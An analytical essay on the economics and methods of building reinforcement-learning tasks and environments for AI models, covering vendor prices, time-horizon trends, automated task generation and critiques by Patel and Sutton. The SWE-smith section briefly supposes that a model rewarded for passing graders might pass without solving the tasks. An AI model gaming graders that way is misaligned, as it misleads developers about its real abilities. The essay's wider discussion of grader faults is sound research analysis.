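In early 2026, roughly halfway through the year that Mechanize had given itself, Barber and Denain heard that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. A price of $20,000 was possible but rare, and came up for especially complex software engineering. The geometric mean of the usual range is about $630. If "a few thousand" means $3,000, Mechanize's forecast was nearly five times that figure at that point. Dividing the forecast by ten, as Greenblatt suggested, gives $300, which is about half of $630.

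Those prices don't measure quality directly. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same tasks to other developers. A developer that pays $2,000 for an exclusive task may therefore be getting the same work as one that pays $400 or $500 for a shared task, and paying the rest to keep the task from other developers.

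Environments add to the cost. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for better copies of complicated products such as the messaging program Slack. *Don't build an RL environment startup* reports that leading developers regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of Salesforce, which keeps customer records, and Linear, which tracks software projects.

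If a copy supports 200 tasks, the $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each task and the $300,000 copy adds $1,500. An accurate copy of a complicated program can therefore cost as much per task as the task itself. This gives the developer a good reason to order many tasks for the same program, even if its model would learn more from a variety of programs.

Mechanize's forecast ran to August 2026, but developers don't seem to have published what they were paying per task by then. The figures published since mid-2026 are for other things. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $14 to $70) per task for work that can take hours. This is the writer's pay and excludes spending on review or software, so it can't be compared with a vendor's price. The Information,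 a technology news site, reported in about July 2026 that data startups were paying heating and air-conditioning companies $150,000 for data, but that isn't a price per task.

Higher prices may not mean higher quality. Yunzhong He, a researcher at Scale AI, told the podcast Silicon Valley 101 in October 2026 that buyers had quickly used up most of the easily obtained rubrics in each expert field. When the easy material runs out, new tasks cost more to make even if they are no better than earlier ones.

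### Full-time staff or contractors

Mechanize predicted that full-time experts would replace contractors. According to the same reports, Alibaba and ByteDance, which both train their own models, were still paying professionals by the task in September 2026. The contributor in The Information's story is Robby Hogle, a former investment banker who runs an air-conditioning firm with 14 employees in Michigan. He began working for the startup micro1 as a side job. He thinks up tedious tasks from his own office, such as processing suppliers' invoices and payroll, and compares how well different models handle them.

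Hogle still runs the business, which is why he has the deep knowledge that Mechanize wants. A specialist who leaves a profession to write tasks full-time will understand models better each month but may gradually lose touch with how the work is done.

Yunzhong He said that people whom a company trains as full-time staff are more capable than a crowd of contractors, but are less flexible and may produce less. He also said that the quality of each contractor's work is harder to guarantee. Flexibility matters a lot when buyers change their minds every month, as Huxiu's supply-chain insider said they do in China, but less on a project that takes one team half a year.

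Some developers have moved in Mechanize's direction by bringing more of the work in-house. Permanent staff will probably continue to design environments and review tasks, while practitioners contribute a few hours at a time. In that case, extra money would do the most good if it paid for permanent staff, because they are the ones who take months to train.

### What the length of tasks shows about the trend

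To test Greenblatt's forecast, we need a measure of overall progress. He uses the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR mostly pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the model usually finishes much faster.

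Two weeks before his essay on environments, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. If good environments had caused a jump, horizons should have started doubling much faster than every 135 days.

Time horizons seemed to jump in early 2026. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. METR's estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR published the GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 results 198 days apart, and the increase between them is 2.4 doublings,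 or one about every 83 days.

But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end implies doubling every 163 days and the high end every 41 days, so the result is consistent with both Greenblatt's trend and a sharp acceleration.

METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new set cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. No model had improved, so the choice of tasks alone can shift the estimate by 20 days. Since the estimate covers the period since 2024, some of the speed-up happened before Greenblatt wrote.

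Two later analyses bear on how far we can trust the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

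Fithian's result affects the comparison with earlier years. Working backwards from GPT-5 with Greenblatt's doubling times gives a longest horizon of about 11 minutes at the start of 2024 and about 45 minutes a year later, so much of the progress in 2024 fell in the easy stretch. If horizons had only kept doubling at the same rate since September 2025, models would have been improving faster than before.

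By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities. It gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months, or about 122 days, which is slightly shorter than Greenblatt's 135. So progress on checkable software tasks has at least kept to the trend he described, and may have been much faster.

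### Why the trend can't settle the matter

Better environments are only one of several things that changed after September 2025. Developers also used more computing for reinforcement learning, and the early 2026 essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to this. The developers' researchers also got more help from AI. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at customer prices and found that it had recently been doubling about once a month. If coding agents make research faster, models could improve faster even with last year's training tasks.

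A steady trend is also hard to interpret, because it would look the same whether environments improved at a constant pace or stagnated while some other advance made up the difference. Greenblatt's argument is a sound reason not to forecast a jump, but the trend can't confirm his belief that better environments drove much of the progress.

METR's chart also covers mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with automatic checks, where good training tasks are easiest to make. Horizons seem to be much shorter for other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

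In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, a task that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A grader for this kind of work is hard to write even with a lot of money, so fast progress on software is weak evidence that money has improved tasks in law or banking.

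A direct test would train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing, one on tasks bought in 2025 and the other on an equal number bought in 2026. The difference in their performance on work neither had seen would measure how much the tasks had improved. The Chinese buyers who train a model with and without one supplier's data already run a similar test on a small scale.

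## The view that models will build the tasks

People can only write tasks so fast, however much a developer spends. At five hours each, the average for Handshake's bankers, the nearly one million tasks behind Beam would have taken about 2,500 working years to write. Language models can already write code, build simulated software and make up problems, so some researchers expect them to take over most of this work.

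Stronger models also run out of useful tasks sooner. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) found that after a small model had trained at length on 136,000 tasks, only about a quarter of them still gave it a mixture of successes and failures to learn from. That model had kept improving for more than 2,000 steps, but a stronger model trained with the same method stopped improving after about 300. Lu and colleagues argue that human-written problems are too expensive and cover too few fields to make up the shortage. Puzzle-generating programs are also limited, because a person has to design each one.

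In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue for generating environments as well as tasks. A model that practises thousands of tasks under one set of rules may fail when the rules change, so they want programs and models to produce environments with different rules. This is a position paper, but other groups have built working systems.

### Planting bugs in working code

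Breaking a program is much easier than fixing one, so *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) made 50,137 programming tasks by introducing bugs into 128 open-source Python projects.

An AI agent first installs a project and runs its tests. A person checks the installation steps, which takes about seven minutes, and spends another minute making sure a program can read the test results. The pipeline then creates bugs in four ways:

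- A language model rewrites a function, either with orders to add a mistake or from a description alone, which often produces one anyway.
- A simple program makes random edits, such as deleting a condition.
- A model undoes an improvement that the project's programmers once made.
- The pipeline combines several bugs from the same part of the code.

A candidate bug becomes a task if one of the project's own tests used to pass and now fails. About half of the candidates qualified. A model then writes a bug report, the failing tests become the grader, and the original code is the reference solution.

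All this cost $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The money covered bug reports for only 10,000 of the 50,000 tasks. Reports for the other 40,000, at 2.54 cents each, would have added about $1,000, bringing the total to less than five cents per task. Vendors usually charge at least $200 per task, so 50,000 tasks would cost at least $10 million. Mechanize would reply that models learn more from the expensive tasks.

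To test how much a model could learn from the cheap tasks, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of them, then trained a smaller Qwen model to imitate 5,016 successful attempts. The Qwen model's score rose from 6.8% to 40.2% on the 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had approved. Because the training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, the result doesn't show whether a model rewarded for passing the graders would find ways to pass without solving the tasks.

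The researchers also compared the kinds of bug by training an even smaller model on 507 successful attempts at fixing each kind. The model scored 9.2% when trained on undone improvements, 8.8% when trained on functions rewritten from a description and 8.6% when trained on random edits. Those scores are too close to tell apart, but the model scored only 5.7% when trained on bugs that a model had planted on purpose.

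However, planted bugs may not resemble real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that SWE-smith's bugs are heavily weighted towards logic errors and miss problems common in large programs, such as two components with incompatible ways of exchanging data. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a newer method that starts from real bug fixes. Its bugs were judged more realistic than SWE-smith's in 55.9% of comparisons, and bugs from a harder version of the method in 61.2% (50% would be a tie). Quantity is less of a problem. The pipeline in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) produced about 140,000 candidate bugs from just 77 projects.

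### Hiding part of a text

Most expert writing comes without tests for checking a model's answers. Lu and colleagues turn it into checkable questions by hiding a passage and asking the model to recognise the missing text.

One of their examples is a textbook answer about what happens when ammonia solution meets copper sulfate. GPT-5 finds an important step, here the equation for ammonia reacting with water, and replaces it with a blank. It then writes several wrong equations that look similar. The model in training sees the answer with the blank and picks from the options, and the grader only has to compare its choice with the key. The researchers made over 700,000 tasks this way from science textbooks, programming problems without tests, and forum solutions to mathematics problems.

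They switched to multiple choice after trying open-ended blanks. The model usually ignored the blank and solved the whole problem from scratch, and it failed every attempt on more than 83% of those tasks. With three options, it could often eliminate the wrong ones without working out the missing step. With nine options, over 70% of the mathematics tasks produced both successes and failures in 16 attempts.

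That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model guessing at random among nine options would get both right and wrong answers on about 85% of tasks. GRPO also rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

The results on other tests, most of which aren't multiple choice, are better evidence. Further training on the old tasks alone improved the small model's science score by 0.13 percentage points, while adding the new tasks improved it by 3.48. In mathematics, the gains were 0.63 points without the new tasks and 2.71 with them, and in programming they were 0.95 and 2.12. The stronger model, which had stopped improving, lost an average of 0.79 points without the new tasks and gained an average of 2.27 with them.

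Lu and colleagues then made 180,000 cybersecurity tasks from web pages. After 100 steps of training on them, the stronger model's average score on three cybersecurity tests rose by 4.44 points. Most of that came from a 10-point rise on one multiple-choice test, while scores on the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points. Some of the gain may therefore reflect practice with the multiple-choice format.

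### A game between a writer and a solver

In Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), a language model called GLM-5.1 invents tasks and another model tries to solve them. GLM-5.1 picks a field, such as a day spa, and creates a small database, functions for searching and changing it, an instruction, a solution and a grader. The first spa task is to book a Swedish massage with any available massage therapist.

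The grader must give zero to the untouched database and full marks after the writer's solution has run. A weaker model, GPT-5-mini, then makes 20 attempts, and the task goes into the collection if at least 80% succeed. Next, the writer produces four harder versions by adding, for example, a budget, irrelevant records or misspelled instructions. Each version has its own target pass rate, down to 20% or less for the hardest. If GPT-5-mini does too well or too badly, the writer revises the task and tries again.

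More than 1,000 copies of the writer ran for several days with barely any supervision and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 fields. Prime Intellect used the tasks for reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, whose average reward rose from 30% to about 70% in 200 steps. That reward was measured on the same tasks the model trained on, so the rise doesn't show that the skill transfers to other tasks.

A second experiment tested transfer by training a Nemotron model to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's attempts. The Nemotron model's score on BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, rose from 18.9% to 52.3%. On MCP-Atlas, which requires longer sequences of such calls, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. The finished version of the model, which was trained on far more data, scores 73.5% and 45.5% on the two tests. The experiment started from a base model with almost no ability to use tools,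 so part of the gain probably came from learning the format.

The hardest spa task shows what can go wrong when nobody from the field looks at the tasks. A pregnant customer asks for a massage with soft pressure. GLM-5.1 usually books the prenatal massage, which the database lists as medium pressure, and fails. The grader marks a couples massage as correct because its pressure is light. A spa manager might well choose the prenatal massage too. In an easier version, the customer gives a budget of $200, but Prime Intellect describes the limit as $195. If the grader uses the lower figure, it will reject a $198 booking that is within the customer's budget.

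### Applications that improve after every graded run

A model can't practise on real email or bank accounts, where its mistakes would affect real people. Microsoft researchers therefore had AI agents build imitations, as *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) describes.

People write a few example scenarios and tasks. Agents expand these into a specification and a list of claims about how the application should behave, then build the application with a working database. Other agents test the claims by using the application as a person would, and repair the application until at least 95% of the claims hold. Agents then write tasks about records that exist in the database, check that each task is possible, and read the correct outcome from the database.

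The repairs continue after a model starts attempting the tasks. Agents attribute each failure to the application, the task, the grader or the model. They fix faults in the first three, and only failures caused by the model are used for training. Repairs must not make a task easier.

On an imitation lodging site, for example, AI agents couldn't operate the control for the number of guests, so their bookings kept the default number and failed. A person would have set the number easily and not noticed a problem. Fixing the control raised the share of affected bookings that could succeed from 48% to 78%. In an imitation chat program, the grader no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks that could be graded from 34% to 99%.

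The researchers trained a fairly small Qwen model to imitate 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4 in ten applications and two sets of practice controls. Its average score rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. Reinforcement learning in five of the applications then raised its score on a separate set of 125 tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of about a dozen tasks. The imitation training had also raised its score on WebVoyager, a test that uses real websites, from 66.5% to 71.5%.

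Pandya and colleagues credit these gains to the depth of the applications and to practice on specific weaknesses, more than to the number of environments. An application is deep, in their sense, if it supports every step of the work that its tasks require. They compared shallow and deep imitations of two websites by testing the trained models on the real ones:

| Website | Before training | After shallow imitation | After deep imitation |
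|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

Each site had only a few dozen test tasks, so the drop on Allrecipes may amount to two tasks. The evidence for targeted practice is stronger. Training on date pickers, the small calendars on booking sites, raised the model's success rate on unfamiliar designs from 34% to 54%.

The number of environments mattered too. Giving the model roughly three times as many attempts to imitate in the same environments hardly changed results on real websites, but WebVoyager scores kept rising as the researchers added environments. The researchers' results are a good argument against mass-producing shallow copies, but they don't show that twelve good environments are enough.

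### What people still supply

In all four methods, people have stopped writing each task by hand, but they still decide a good deal:

| Method | Source material | Rules and templates | Choice of field | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Python projects with tests | Ways of damaging code | Popular Python packages | About eight minutes per project |
| Lu and colleagues | Forums, textbooks and web pages | Instructions for hiding text | Science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity | No routine check of each task |
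| Prime Intellect | None | Task format, nine ways to add difficulty and target pass rates | Left to the model | Barely any supervision |
| Pandya and colleagues | Example scenarios and some public data | Roles for the agents and pass marks | Ten kinds of application and two kinds of control | Supervision and quality checks throughout |

Much of the human work is also easy to overlook because it went into the source material. SWE-smith's tasks cost pennies because programmers had already spent years writing the projects and their tests. A developer who wanted similar tasks for insurance claims would first have to find or build something equivalent.

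Prime Intellect's method requires the least human input, so it can cover a thousand fields. But the spa tasks then only have to match a language model's account of how a spa works.

### How close models are to working alone

In 2025 Greenblatt expected models' help to grow gradually, and saw no reason to expect a particular threshold, because models would be able to help people build mediocre environments before they could build good ones alone. He accepted that models building their own training environments could in principle accelerate progress, but he didn't expect to see much of this acceleration in the overall trend.

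He did guess that to build environments mostly autonomously, a model would probably have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take people 24 hours, since engineers might need a few days to make a good new class of environment. He thought this might be three years away, in 2028. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was then 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Reaching 24 hours would take about 5.8 doublings, or one every 187 days over three years. That is a cautious pace, since Greenblatt had estimated that 50% horizons were doubling every 135 days.

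By February 2026, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about an hour. Estimates for later models vary enormously. Naam cites an extrapolation from benchmark scores that puts the best model at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, apparently also at 80% success. If that is right, models passed Greenblatt's mark about two years early. But Naam points out that it is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which works out at 12 and 9 minutes. (The smaller gaps given earlier compare each company's figure with an extrapolation for the same model.)

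Building an environment involves both kinds of work. Much of it is writing software that agents can test as they go, and for that part the benchmark figure may be a fair guide. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with automatic checks.

Deciding whether a task is realistic and its grader is fair takes judgement, which models are weaker at. The AI-designed evaluations that failed to satisfy METR's staff are a close comparison, because an evaluation has the same parts as a training task. Newsroom America reports that in another of METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

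The four methods fit Greenblatt's gradual picture fairly well. In April 2025, a person still had to check how each SWE-smith project was installed. A year later, GLM-5.1 was inventing task families for days almost unattended, and Microsoft's agents were building applications with dozens of database tables. None of this required a model that was reliable on 24-hour tasks. Greenblatt may still be right that models need roughly that level of reliability to do the work well alone, since Microsoft kept people in charge of quality.

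### Whether a model can teach more than it knows

Another objection is that a model can only write tasks about what it already understands, so training on them won't make it more capable. Prime Intellect's results give this some support. GLM-5.1 passed the hardest tasks in its own collection 79% of the time on average, and the median one 98% of the time. At a 98% pass rate, most groups of 16 attempts contain no failure to learn from. Prime Intellect concedes that GLM-5.1 has little left to learn from the collection, and plans to make harder tasks by testing them on stronger solvers.

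Imitation is also limited because a student model that copies GPT-5.4's successes gets no examples of recovering from mistakes that GPT-5.4 doesn't make. Even so, Microsoft's much smaller model beat GPT-5.4 on three of the 14 test sets, including email, where it scored 81.1% against 74.5%. This may be because it copied only attempts that had passed the grader. Reinforcement learning can go further because the student learns from its own attempts and doesn't need to be shown the answer.

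The main reply to the objection is that a task can be easier to write or check than to solve. A program can easily create a bug by deleting a line of code, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in only 36% of its 17,906 attempts to repair SWE-smith's bugs. The writer doesn't need to be more capable than the solver if it has information that the solver lacks. In SWE-smith, that information is the original code. In Golden Goose, it is the hidden passage, which may contain an expert's reasoning that GPT-5 couldn't have produced.

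This works best when there is a correct original to break or hide. Lu and colleagues hope to extend their method to law and medicine, which have plenty of professional literature. A model could learn to pick out the missing step in a published legal argument, but the writer has already decided which issues matter, and a lawyer advising a client has to make that decision first.

Making tasks hard enough for a strong model also tends to concentrate the faulty ones. Suppose that a share *d* of a model's tasks have faults that make the solver fail, and that a share *h* of the sound tasks are hard enough to keep. If the pipeline keeps every task that the solver usually fails, the share of faulty tasks among them is:

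$$\frac{d}{d + (1 - d)h}$$

If 5% of tasks are faulty and half of the sound ones are hard enough to keep, about 10% of the kept tasks are faulty. If the solver improves until only 5% of the sound tasks are hard enough, the faulty share rises to 51%. The pipeline can throw out impossible tasks by requiring an occasional success, but that wouldn't remove the couples massage task, which GLM-5.1 passes 22% of the time.

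## The view that collecting tasks skill by skill is the wrong approach

Whether people or models write the tasks, someone has to decide in advance what the model should practise. Some critics think this is a mistake and argue that a capable learner would pick up a job by doing it, as a new employee does. On this view, a developer that has to buy tasks for every skill is working around a weakness in its methods.

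### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers pay a whole supply chain of companies to teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't rehearse every program they might ever need. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn such skills at work, and that human-like AI isn't close if they won't.

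Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that the training would only cover slides as that lab prepares them. Another lab would need its own training, and so would other small tasks in the same lab.

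In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimated that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel gives no source for the number of experts, but there is some support for it, since Handshake recruited 172 bankers to make 100 tasks.

Pass-or-fail grading explains some of this inefficiency. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a long attempt at a reasoning problem yields less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. At a pass rate of *p*, the average information in one result is:

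$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail grade conveys one bit of information when the model passes half the time, and an average of 0.14 bits when it passes 2% of the time, about the lowest pass rate that buyers accept. A supervisor conveys far more by explaining in one sentence what a biologist's assistant got wrong.

Larger models do learn more from each example, but Patel doubts that size can close the gap. He relies on the "Chinchilla" formula for the prediction error *L* of a model with *N* parameters (adjustable numbers) after pretraining on *D* tokens of text:

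$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

An infinitely large model would remove only the middle term. If computing had been split efficiently between model size and data, the published exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) imply that the last term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The infinite model would therefore need about 8.5 times less text (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel estimates that people take in about 200 million words by adulthood, at least 50,000 times less than a leading model is trained on. However, the formula describes pretraining, and he concedes that reinforcement learning has no comparable public trend.

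### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, objects to expert data on broader grounds. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a program that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs made by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

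Silver and Sutton think expert grading limits what a model can learn. An expert who scores a plan before anyone has tried it will mark down a good strategy that experts don't yet appreciate, so the model can't discover it. They would instead base rewards on the consequences of the model's actions. A baking assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, and a fitness assistant from heart rate, sleep and steps.

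Most rubrics are expert opinions of this kind, so the objection applies to much of what vendors sell. It applies less to programming tasks, where the grader runs the code and observes the result. But grading by real consequences can be slow and noisy. Handshake's bankers can grade a merger model the same day, while the merger itself may take years to succeed or fail, for reasons that have little to do with the spreadsheet.

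Sutton also agrees with Patel's point about jobs. He said in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that people become useful at work by learning about their own part of the world, including their particular colleagues and clients, and that the world is too big for anyone to put all of that into a model beforehand.

This criticism also extends to machine-made tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake", and his former student Javed argued that people still have to decide which data is good. For example, for a drone that navigates by echoes like a bat, a developer would first have to hire experts to work out what to simulate. When the interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies had trained mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built and kept correcting the simulation. Microsoft's agents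 now make some such corrections to their imitation applications under human supervision.

Developers can't yet buy what Sutton recommends. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time. He and Javed call the new company Oak Lab. One obstacle to learning in real time is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new example damages what a network has already learned. Sutton and Javed propose giving every connection its own learning speed, so that most connections hardly change, and regularly adding new random units. Javed doesn't think developers can simply apply these methods to an existing model, so they would have to train a new one from scratch.

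He doesn't object to training a model before release, as long as it keeps learning afterwards. A company could accept most of Oak Lab's argument and still buy expert tasks to give its models a good start.

### The bet on broad training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 by calling it a "red herring" to treat reinforcement learning as different from pretraining. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction, and the model didn't generalise well to other kinds of writing. Later models generalised well once developers trained them on text from across the internet. Amodei expects the same improvement as reinforcement learning expands from mathematics and programming to a wide range of tasks.

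If he is right, a spreadsheet task is only partly meant to teach spreadsheets. Patel describes the bet fairly in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from June 2026. Developers hope that millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach a model to keep working on an unfamiliar problem for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity. The model could then learn about a particular company from the company's documents and messages while working, without any change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

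Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, likewise calls the difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and expects better management of context, the material in front of a model, to solve much of it. Patel doubts that this can go on indefinitely, because context takes up so much memory. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes per token. A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour gets through about two million in six months of work, which at one token per word would require 640 gigabytes for a single user. Newer designs compress context, so this suggests that the approach will be expensive but doesn't prove that it will fail.

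Inefficient training can also be profitable. A person who needed millions of practice problems to learn accounting would never earn back the cost, but a developer trains a model once and uses it in billions of sessions. Patel accepts this for common tasks, and agrees that it makes sense to teach all models to use browsers and terminals. But he objects that most jobs also require company-specific knowledge.

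By June, Patel also saw a use for the tasks. He imagined a model in late 2027 that works beside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up. The developer then trains the underlying model to make the same predictions without the week's context that it made with that context. This only works if the model is already competent enough to do useful work, and Patel credits RLVR with providing that competence. There may therefore be a middle case between the two in his December dilemma, in which models get basic skills from purchased tasks and learn on the job gradually. He had guessed that human-level learning of this kind could take another five to ten years.

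### What transfers between fields

Sutton told Patel, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere", meaning that nothing in current methods makes training on one problem help with others. In his view, people keep adjusting the methods until the results happen to generalise.

*Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model with the same reinforcement-learning method on 5,000 prompts each, and varied the subject and the grader. Some copies got mathematics problems or questions from many subjects, and a program or model checked the final answer. Others got ordinary chat requests, and a reward model scored the whole reply. The last row of the table shows General-Reasoner, a model that other researchers trained on 230,000 prompts.

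| Training prompts | Grader | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| 5,000 mixed subjects | Answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| 5,000 chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| 230,000 mixed subjects | Answer checker | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 |

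The mathematics prompts contained almost no programming, yet training on them improved programming by 24 points. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. But the chat score, the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the reply to a reference reply, stayed below 36 whenever the grader only checked answers, even with 46 times as many prompts. For an employer who wants good memos, a grader that scores memos on quality may matter more than another 200,000 questions with answer keys.

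Some of the programming gain may not be new skill. A larger Qwen model scored 32.9 on the programming test before training on mathematics, well below the smaller model, and 87.2 afterwards. The larger model is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming than the smaller one, so part of its gain may have come from learning to present its code in a usable form. Yin and colleagues checked for this in mathematics and found that most of the improvement came from better reasoning. Sutton objects more generally that nobody knows what a language model saw in pretraining, so a good result on a new problem may not be generalisation.

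Training in one field can also harm another. Further training on mathematics lowered the chat model's chat score from 61.2 to 52.2. A copy trained from the start on half mathematics and half chat prompts, with the reward model scoring both, kept the gain in mathematics but reached only 54.0 on chat.

These are single replies from small models, and professional work takes many steps. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Patel also draws on a remark by Amodei that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. If short tasks don't prepare a model for long ones, developers will have to buy the expensive long ones too.

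### How many tasks a skill needs

Yin and colleagues also trained the small model on different numbers of chat prompts:

| Chat prompts | Rounds of training | Mathematics | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 76.4 | 34.8 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 79.2 | 61.2 |

The first 1,000 prompts produced about two thirds of the gain in mathematics and all of the gain in programming. The chat score was still rising at 5,000 prompts, which suggests that open-ended work needs more tasks than work with checkable answers.

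But every run went through its prompts 15 times, so the larger sets also got more training. The first doubling added 11.6 points and the second added 14.8, and the extra training could account for much of that. Training on the same 1,000 prompts for 60 rounds would show how much of the gain came from extra training. If the score came close to 61, developers could reuse a small set of good tasks and buy fewer, but if it stayed near 35, they would need new ones.

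The human contribution was also larger than the 5,000 prompts, because the reward model had already learned from a large collection of people's preferences. A developer that wanted to repeat the experiment in insurance or nursing might first have to collect similar judgements from insurers or nurses.

### The size of the job

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used a language model to match these tasks to the prompts in 29 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models. Only 208 occupations have a task with at least five matching prompts. The benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

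Coverage is very uneven. It reaches 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 kinds of healthcare practitioner. Lawyers' tasks are well covered, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks barely appear.

The map covers only public tests, and developers may have private training tasks for many of the areas it shows as empty. Mercor calls the results provisional because it left out benchmarks that models have largely mastered and capped the number of benchmarks in each group of occupations. Mercor also sells expert data, so gaps are good for its business. Some of the uncovered work is physical, and practice with documents wouldn't teach it.

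Even so, O*NET allows a rough estimate of what it would cost to collect tasks for everything. Suppose that a developer bought 100 training tasks for each listed job task at $1,000 each, a price within the usual range:

$$18{,}797 \times 100 \times \$1{,}000 \approx \$1.9 \text{ billion}$$

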